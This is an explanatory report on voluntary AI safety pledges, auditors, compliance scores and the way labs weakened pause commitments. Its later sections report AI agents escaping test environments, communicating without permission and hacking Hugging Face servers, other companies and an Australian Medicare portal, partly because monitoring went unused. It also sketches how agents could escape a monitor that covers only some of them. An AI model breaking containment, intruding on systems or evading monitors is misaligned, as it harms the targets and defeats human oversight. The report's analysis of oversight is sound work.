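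The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, but they gave the accord no staff or budget of its own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms may explain why Zuckerberg signed. Nothing in the four layers lets one lab inspect or overrule another, so the accord fits his view that each company should look after its own products.

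Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing. This is not evidence that their companies have weaker safeguards, but it does mean that nobody can hold them to these four promises.

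The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. The White House's list of companies includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which was on the September list. Both are Musk's companies.

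The commitments vary in strength. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is a definite commitment, but the companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by its deadline, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). The standards due in January are "internal", so each lab can write its own. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the companies set no date for the auditor to finish.

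Outsiders will be able to confirm the roadmap and the auditor most easily, because a roadmap must be public to count as announced and a company can readily name its auditor. An internal team is harder to verify, because a lab could give existing staff a new title without the power to delay a release. A board committee's work is also hard to verify, because its minutes are normally private. A lab could therefore formally meet every deadline without controlling its models any better in February than in November, while another could miss a deadline because it was taking the time to find a demanding auditor.

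### Whether a broken promise could end in court

Trump called the accord both "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". The second phrase is more accurate because the signatories took on no new legal duty. Existing consumer law might still make the promises partly enforceable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that broadly welcomes the accord, points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a lab that makes these commitments publicly and doesn't keep them.

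The FTC's power comes from a statute that bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. To show deception, the agency must identify a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. It has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order on its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. The precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants companies held to their voluntary promises, but the large penalty came only after Facebook was accused of violating the order.

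Some of the accord's promises would support such a case better than others. If a lab told customers that it had hired an independent auditor and it had not, the FTC could point to a clear false statement. "Robust internal controls" would be much harder to use, since experts could disagree in good faith about what is robust. A promise to "aim" for a board meeting would be harder still, because the agency would have to show that the company never meant to hold one. The agency would also have to connect the promise to consumers, which would be harder for a public pledge made alongside a president than for an advertisement.

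The more readily courts punish broken promises, the more reason a company's lawyers have to keep its promises vague. Precise commitments are therefore more informative than vague ones, because a company that makes them accepts a larger risk of losing in court.

A federal case also depends on officials who want to bring it, and Trump told reporters at the signing that AI companies should police themselves. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act. State attorneys general could still bring suits like California's against OpenAI under their own states' consumer laws, regardless of what the federal government does.

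The Cato Institute worries about both too much enforcement and too little. The accord leaves open which agency would decide whether controls are robust, whether a lab that passes its audit is safe from prosecution, and whether the government could go beyond fines and use export controls to shut a model out of the market. An administration could use that uncertainty to punish a lab it disliked. A new lab that never signed would have no obligations unless courts came to treat the accord's practices as the industry's ordinary standard of care. That could take years of litigation, and the standard would bind smaller companies that had no say in the original terms.

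### Auditors that the labs choose for themselves

An audit compares what a company does with a set of criteria. In a financial audit, accounting rules supply the criteria, and separate standards govern how the auditor gathers evidence. In the United States, a public board also inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The accord's auditors will start without such rules, standards or inspections. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or a single testing method.

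Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a lab requires staff to review, within 24 hours, every alert that an AI agent has tried to leave its test environment. The auditor samples 50 alerts and finds that staff reviewed 49 on time, so the control is working almost exactly as intended. But if the alert system monitors only half of the lab's agents, the other half could escape without setting off an alert, and the lab could still pass. To fail the lab, the auditor would have to judge the control inadequate, and would need an agreed standard of adequacy to defend that judgement.

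Letting a lab choose its auditor makes a pass less informative. In the earlier example of 40 keepers and 60 breakers, a pass from the stricter auditor, who failed 70 per cent of breakers, raised the estimate that a lab was a keeper to 67 per cent. Now suppose each lab can approach three such auditors, who judge independently, and hire one that will pass it. All three would fail a breaker only 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so 66 per cent of breakers pass, along with nearly all the keepers. A pass then raises the estimate to only about 50 per cent, even though no auditor has become more lenient or acted dishonestly.

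The Cato Institute favors letting labs choose their auditors because this avoids slow, rigid government licensing while still having specialists examine a lab's claims. It also expects audits to help courts after an accident by showing whether a lab was reckless or had followed the best practice of the time. Both points have some force. Few people outside the labs know how to test these systems, and a slow licensing scheme might exclude some of the best of them. Reputation could also discipline auditors who compete for work, but only if clients and the public could find out which auditors were lenient, and under the accord the reports go to the board committee.

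An auditor of technology companies argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careless audit firms can otherwise undercut those that do the work properly. This is the free-rider problem again, this time among auditors. A thorough audit costs more and is more likely to embarrass the client, so a client that only wants to pass has two reasons to choose a less careful firm.

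SAFA's plan to certify auditors could remove the worst of them from the market. But it may come too late for the accord's signatories, who are to hire their auditors by 31 December, because SAFA might not open until 2027. Even with certification, each lab would still choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor's access matters as much as who chooses or pays it. In September, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of its employees, according to ETV Bharat. The four layers contain no comparable promise, and an auditor who sees only the documents that a lab selects cannot discover a gap like the unwatched agents in the example.

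### The Paris call

Government leaders and company executives signed the Paris call on 9 November 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This would answer the complaint that the labs both write the standards and judge their own compliance. But the commitment means little in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any such standards.

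Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a lab could argue that its current practices are enough. They commit more firmly to having fail-safe mechanisms to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages is useful because OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, where rules that begin at a product's release would not have applied.

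The signatories plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository, which would let researchers compare labs far more easily than they can from each company's own reports. The parties are more tentative about incidents. They see value in aligning how they classify and report serious events, and will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments also take on duties, including providing confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without retaliation.

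The lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Canadian prime minister's office listed only six of those countries but added a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The office said the list was still open, which may explain some of the difference.

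BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. Nvidia, xAI and Amazon appear on neither list. Cohere's chief executive had complained of a cartel over SAFA, but Cohere joined two of SAFA's planners in signing this pledge. The pledge gives public authorities a role, so signing it is at least consistent with his claim that he objects only to who writes the rules.

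Nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the Paris call. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents, but told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The text allows for such regulators but does not create them, so each government would have to set up its own.

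### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles require the least. King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential talks between companies, officials and academics. The foundation published ten principles on 4 December, when the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace. Companies helped draft the principles, but none has formally signed them, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which also cites a BBC report that the companies agreed to them. Royal sources described the companies' work on the text and their attendance as a sign of voluntary support. Without signatures, it is doubtful that the principles count as a pledge.

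Several of the principles concern power more than engineering. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern", which resembles Rost's objection to letting labs make rules for everyone else. Another is that humans must make, and not merely sign off on, any decision to kill or convict a person or to deny them care or liberty. The drafters also want international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself without human help. Developers and those who put AI to use should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

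These principles are hard for a company to break because they are broad and nobody has said what share of responsibility is proportionate. The foundation says it does not want to prescribe a regulatory system, and companies have no duty to report on what they do. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the foundation wants the principles to build trust in AI by making clear the technology's potential and its developers' responsibilities. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and described what engineers would still have to add, including a named person or body accountable at each stage of a system's life and the means to intervene when something goes wrong.

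Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all sent representatives to the palace. Press reports of the launch do not name Meta or xAI among the guests. Huang did not attend in December. At the first meeting, in September, he had argued that each company is responsible for releasing its products safely, and had opposed a coordinated pause.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part in all five arrangements that labs have made or planned since 2023. Google has not signed the Paris call, and Microsoft has not signed the accord or taken part in planning SAFA. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the accord, while xAI has joined only the accord. No Chinese developer has signed either the accord or the Paris call. This uneven membership is a problem if the industry mainly fears a disaster at its least careful member, because a lab can stay out of whichever arrangement would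 constrain it most.

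## How far companies kept the pledges of 2023 and 2024

The accord's first deadlines have not yet passed, so the best record of how companies treat joint promises on AI comes from two older pledges. Sixteen companies made commitments to the Biden White House, starting in July 2023. Nine of them and seven others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers have since scored companies on both pledges and found that some did far more than others and even the best left gaps. Whether the pledges changed what the companies did is much harder to tell from the scores.

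### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The three-page text did not define what would count as keeping any of the eight promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores the promises by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no questions that use the pledge's own wording.

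| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming"), with inside and outside experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft and leaks | 17% or 23%, depending on how Palantir is counted |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made audio and images | 92% |
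| Publish models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |

The researchers looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

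One question concerns access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The pledge called for "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", and a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to code or data. OpenAI earned the point by describing an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic scored zero because it had described tools for managing access without saying that they covered weights. Amazon also scored zero because the researchers found nothing relevant from it. Palantir earned the point by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer.

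Palantir's default marks also explain why the study gives two averages for weight security. The headline average, 17 per cent with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, uses a score of zero for Palantir. In the detailed tables, Palantir has full marks and the average is 23 per cent. No other company earned more than two of the three available points.

The companies scored an average of 53 per cent across all eight promises. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic on 80 per cent and Google on 77 per cent, while Apple came last on 13 per cent. Companies did best on promises that served their interests or did not apply to them. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations that met the study's standard. Half the companies received full marks for watermarking although they made no models that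 produce audio or images.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average and those that signed in September scored 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The study also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for everyone else. This nearly repeats the result for the July signatories, because the Forum's members are the same companies without Inflection, which scored 37 per cent. Two of the study's 30 points were awarded largely for belonging to the Forum, which could account for up to 7 points of the 34-percentage-point gap. The rest may exist because the Forum helps its members keep their promises, or because it attracts companies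 that would have kept them anyway.

Eight signatories have published their own accounts of how they meet the commitments, and the researchers rejected some of their claims. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta's position is defensible, because the pledge asked companies only to "work toward" sharing information and did not say that the information had to be confidential. The wording is loose enough that a company and its critics can sincerely disagree about whether it kept the pledge.

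The study praises Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the steps taken to meet it. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it does not prove that Anthropic kept every commitment. The researchers recommend that future pledges state what evidence would be enough to show that they were kept, and suggest that signatories report on each promise after six months.

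### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Seoul commitments cover severe risks and are easier to check in one respect, because each company had to publish a document by a fixed date. Signatories promised to assess their models' risks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Each company was to publish a safety framework showing how it had done this by the next summit, in France in February 2025. If its approach later changed, it was to publicly explain why, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

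Four more companies joined after the summit, making 20. By March 2025, 12 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The total was still 12 in December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Zhang and colleagues say both failed to honour the commitment, which brings the failures to eight out of 20. Crediting both companies would be more generous and leave six.

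None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework. Chinese regulators do require developers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, whereas the Seoul commitments address catastrophes.

The evidence that a pledge prompted companies to act is stronger for Seoul than for the White House commitments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published the frameworks it called for in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, although Anthropic had published one in September 2023, before the Seoul pledge. The European Union was also drafting rules that would call for such documents, so the pledge may not be the only reason companies published them, and the frameworks' value also depends on their contents.

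### Frameworks that are hard to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The paper scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

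The researchers acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young industry, since airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop theirs. So they also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score that any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median score.

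The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75 per cent and the median 20 per cent. Most companies did not mention an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The state of the science is a weak excuse for these omissions, because a company does not need a research breakthrough to appoint a risk officer. It is a better excuse for low scores on measuring and evaluating risk, where the ceiling was only 39 per cent.

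Vague wording was a more serious obstacle to holding companies to their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

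Suppose a lab's framework says it "may consider" pausing if a model can help build a biological weapon. The lab complies with the framework whether or not it pauses. But in Seoul, companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. A lab can therefore publish its framework on time and follow it fully, but still break its Seoul commitment.

Under several frameworks, labs also judge a model's risk by comparison with what competitors have already released. If one lab lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules. The researchers found revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification, although the signatories had promised in Seoul to explain such changes.

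The vagueness also matters in court. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues observe that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. They suggest that the current frameworks are more useful to companies for developing their own methods than to outsiders for holding them to account. Their scores measure only what the documents promise, not whether a company follows its framework or takes more care than it has written down.

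### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' behaviour and their models' performance as well as their promises. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, including test results, safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

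Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each grading only the areas they knew. Using the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0, the institute averaged the grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Grade, December 2025 | Grade and score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
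| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | No | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F (0.33) |

A company's signature at Seoul is a weak predictor of its grade. Alibaba did not sign and scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did. Spence's theory predicts roughly this for a signature that is easy to give. The top four companies have all published frameworks, but so has xAI, and the panel found that nothing in xAI's procedures connected its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

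Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades and only Meta received a higher one. The institute had added two headings and one panellist between editions, so a small change in a company's grade may not reflect a change in its conduct. However, the reviewers specifically objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement ready.

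Companies got their lowest grades for preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where none scored above a D+. They did better on sharing information, where Anthropic earned a B+. The panel also asked who inside a company could stop a release. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Such questions test a safety framework better than its length does, because they concern what happens when safety staff and management disagree.

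### How much weight the scores can bear

All three studies depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep some of the others in full and still score zero on them. A lab can also be acting responsibly when it stays silent on security, since details of how it protects its model weights might help a thief. The researchers reply that at least one company had disclosed something on each security question, so others could probably say more without endangering anything. A company that ignores the Index's survey loses credit for not answering and leaves the graders with less evidence on everything else.

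The scores can also be too generous. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gave Meta a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though the study says that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited companies for helpful steps even when they also acted against them. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. The figure of 53 per cent may therefore overstate or understate how much companies did.

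The results also depend on judgement. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially gave the same answer 75.6 per cent of the time, whereas two people awarding points at random, each at the final rate of 53 per cent, would agree about half the time. The institute's panellists could weigh the evidence within each area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. One of the institute's headings is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company that opposes such a ban loses credit for a policy disagreement, however careful its engineers are.

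Anthropic came first in both the SaferAI study and the Index, but the two results are not fully independent. The institute's own panel graded the companies for the Index, but the institute took its headings for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI had collected. The White House study used a separate method and put Anthropic second.

No study estimates what signatories would have done if they had not signed. The White House study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign, so it cannot show whether the pledge changed signatories' behaviour. Suppose their average had risen from 40 per cent before the pledge to 53 per cent afterwards. If similar companies that never signed had also risen by 13 points over the same period, there would be no reason to credit the pledge with any of the improvement, but if those companies' scores had not changed,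 the pledge might explain all of it.

AI has no equivalent of the inspection records that Potoski and Prakash used to estimate the effect of an environmental club. Researchers who find improvement in 2026 will also have to decide how much of it to attribute to pledges and how much to the threat of legal penalties. The Future of Life Institute notes that five labs published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

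### Letting an outsider check

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes a remedy for companies' silence about whether they kept their pledges. An independent reviewer would examine a lab's internal records, interview its staff and report whether it was following its own safety framework. The reviewer could see confidential material and publish only a conclusion, so a lab could show that it protected its model weights without revealing how. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews when the paper appeared.

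The proposal ranges from a minimal version to a comprehensive one. In the minimal version, a big accounting firm reads policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. The company need not delay a release if the firm finds a breach. In the comprehensive version, accountants and AI specialists also examine internal reports and technical systems every year. They turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain releases until it complies in key areas. Either version would be consistent with the accord's promise of an external auditor.

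Research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. But reviews take up managers' time, smaller developers may struggle to afford them, and a reviewer could leak a lab's secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that public companies suffered through third parties between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions that banks and other sensitive industries already use, such as logging every file a reviewer opens. The group includes people from METR and SaferAI, and they name METR as a possible reviewer, so some of them might benefit if labs adopted such reviews.

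Like the accord's audits, a compliance review takes the company's own rules as given. Cohere, whose framework scored lowest in the SaferAI study, could pass one. Homewood and colleagues leave it to other work to assess adequacy, meaning whether following a framework would keep risks acceptably low. A lab that expects only a compliance review has a reason to promise less, since a looser framework is easier to comply with. Reviewers would also need to report on adequacy to remove that incentive.

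## What labs did when keeping a promise was costly

The compliance scores give a lab the same credit for keeping a promise that required no sacrifice as for keeping one that delayed a product. By Spence's reasoning, the harder promises reveal more about a lab. Since early 2025, several labs have had to choose between keeping a commitment and protecting a launch date, a lead over a competitor or their reputation.

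The published cases are a poor sample of what labs do when a promise is hard to keep. If labs kept 90 of 100 such promises, and journalists reported half of the ten broken ones and one in 30 of the kept ones, the public would hear about five broken promises and three kept ones. A lab's press office is biased the other way, toward publicizing the promises the lab kept. Case reports can therefore establish what a lab did, and sometimes why, but not how often labs keep their promises.

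### A late safety report at Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, when the leading labs were bringing out new models within weeks of one another. It had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations of its significant new models, and at Seoul to be open about how it handled severe risks. But it published no safety report with the model. Google said the release was experimental and the documentation would follow. About three weeks later it published a six-page "model card" (a summary of how a model works and performed in tests), which outside experts criticised as thin.

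In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. TIME reported that the British government's AI Security Institute got access to the model only after its release in March. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the institute and other outsiders had tested its models.

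Google's defence depends on the word "experimental". The public could already use the model in March, so on an ordinary reading of the White House pledge the report was late. It is harder to prove that Google breached the Seoul text, because that text set a deadline for each company's safety framework but none for reports on individual models. Google faced no penalty beyond bad publicity.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

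Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023, originally contained one of the firmest promises in the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

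The company had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, including twice shortly before an important launch. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the dropped commitment had added "unnecessary complexity", and the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk.

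On the day of the launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had abandoned its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. Both sides described the policies accurately. Anthropic complied with the policy in force at the launch, but only because it had removed an obligation before it came due.

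A much larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at the highest levels. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

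Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

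The company defends this gap by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It concedes that this has not happened yet. The argument is reasonable about the direct effect of a pause, but it neglects the value of an unconditional promise as a signal. Outsiders cannot tell a lab that will stop only when it would lose little by stopping from one that puts its market position first. The new text is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop at intolerable risks, though Anthropic did keep the promise it made in Seoul to explain such changes publicly.

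In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of making arguments it found reasonable. He still thought dropping a commitment openly was more honest than silently breaking it later.

Outsiders gained information in exchange for the lost promise. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to independent reviewers, who may publish their disagreements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. Such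 a review is a more useful check than a company's own assurance. But Anthropic still writes the thresholds, and on 8 July it had revised the one for automated research, saying that the concept had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had promised at Seoul to assess its models' risks throughout development, including before and during training where appropriate. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

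This evidence comes from unnamed employees and from messages seen by the Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took every security concern seriously but recognised "a need to move faster", and he pointed to internal channels for reporting safety problems. He did not deny the exchange in the published reply.

OpenAI's own account supports part of the criticism. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, so testing resumed. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool had also alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the people on call decided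 that the test did not need to stop. The agents went on to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but had not turned that monitoring on for these tests. It later calculated that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, so the failure was partly one of priorities.

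After the hack, OpenAI paused some training of the models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI was slow to notify the Australian government after one of its agents entered a portal for Medicare statistics. The agent entered on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI first told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI had joined the 2023 pledge to share information about risks with governments, but the pledge set no deadline for warning the victim of an incident.

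The 84 days may overstate how long OpenAI knowingly kept quiet, since the company has published little about when it linked its agent to the portal. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. On 28 September it apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

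The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that an official inquiry would examine that failure and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts published since then show delays in Canberra too.

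### How the public learned of the incidents

Companies have described many of these failures themselves despite the legal risk, though some did so after being prompted. The table draws mainly on the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Incident | When the lab or a government made it public | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face | 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it |
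| Anthropic models hacked three organisations | 30 July | Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test runs |
| A Meta model hacked another company | 5 August | No outside prompt reported |
| OpenAI agents wrote to a dormant German wiki | 5 September | Independent researchers had published a report the day before |
| A Google model hacked three companies in May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal had asked Google about it |
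| An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI had emailed the government on 10 September |

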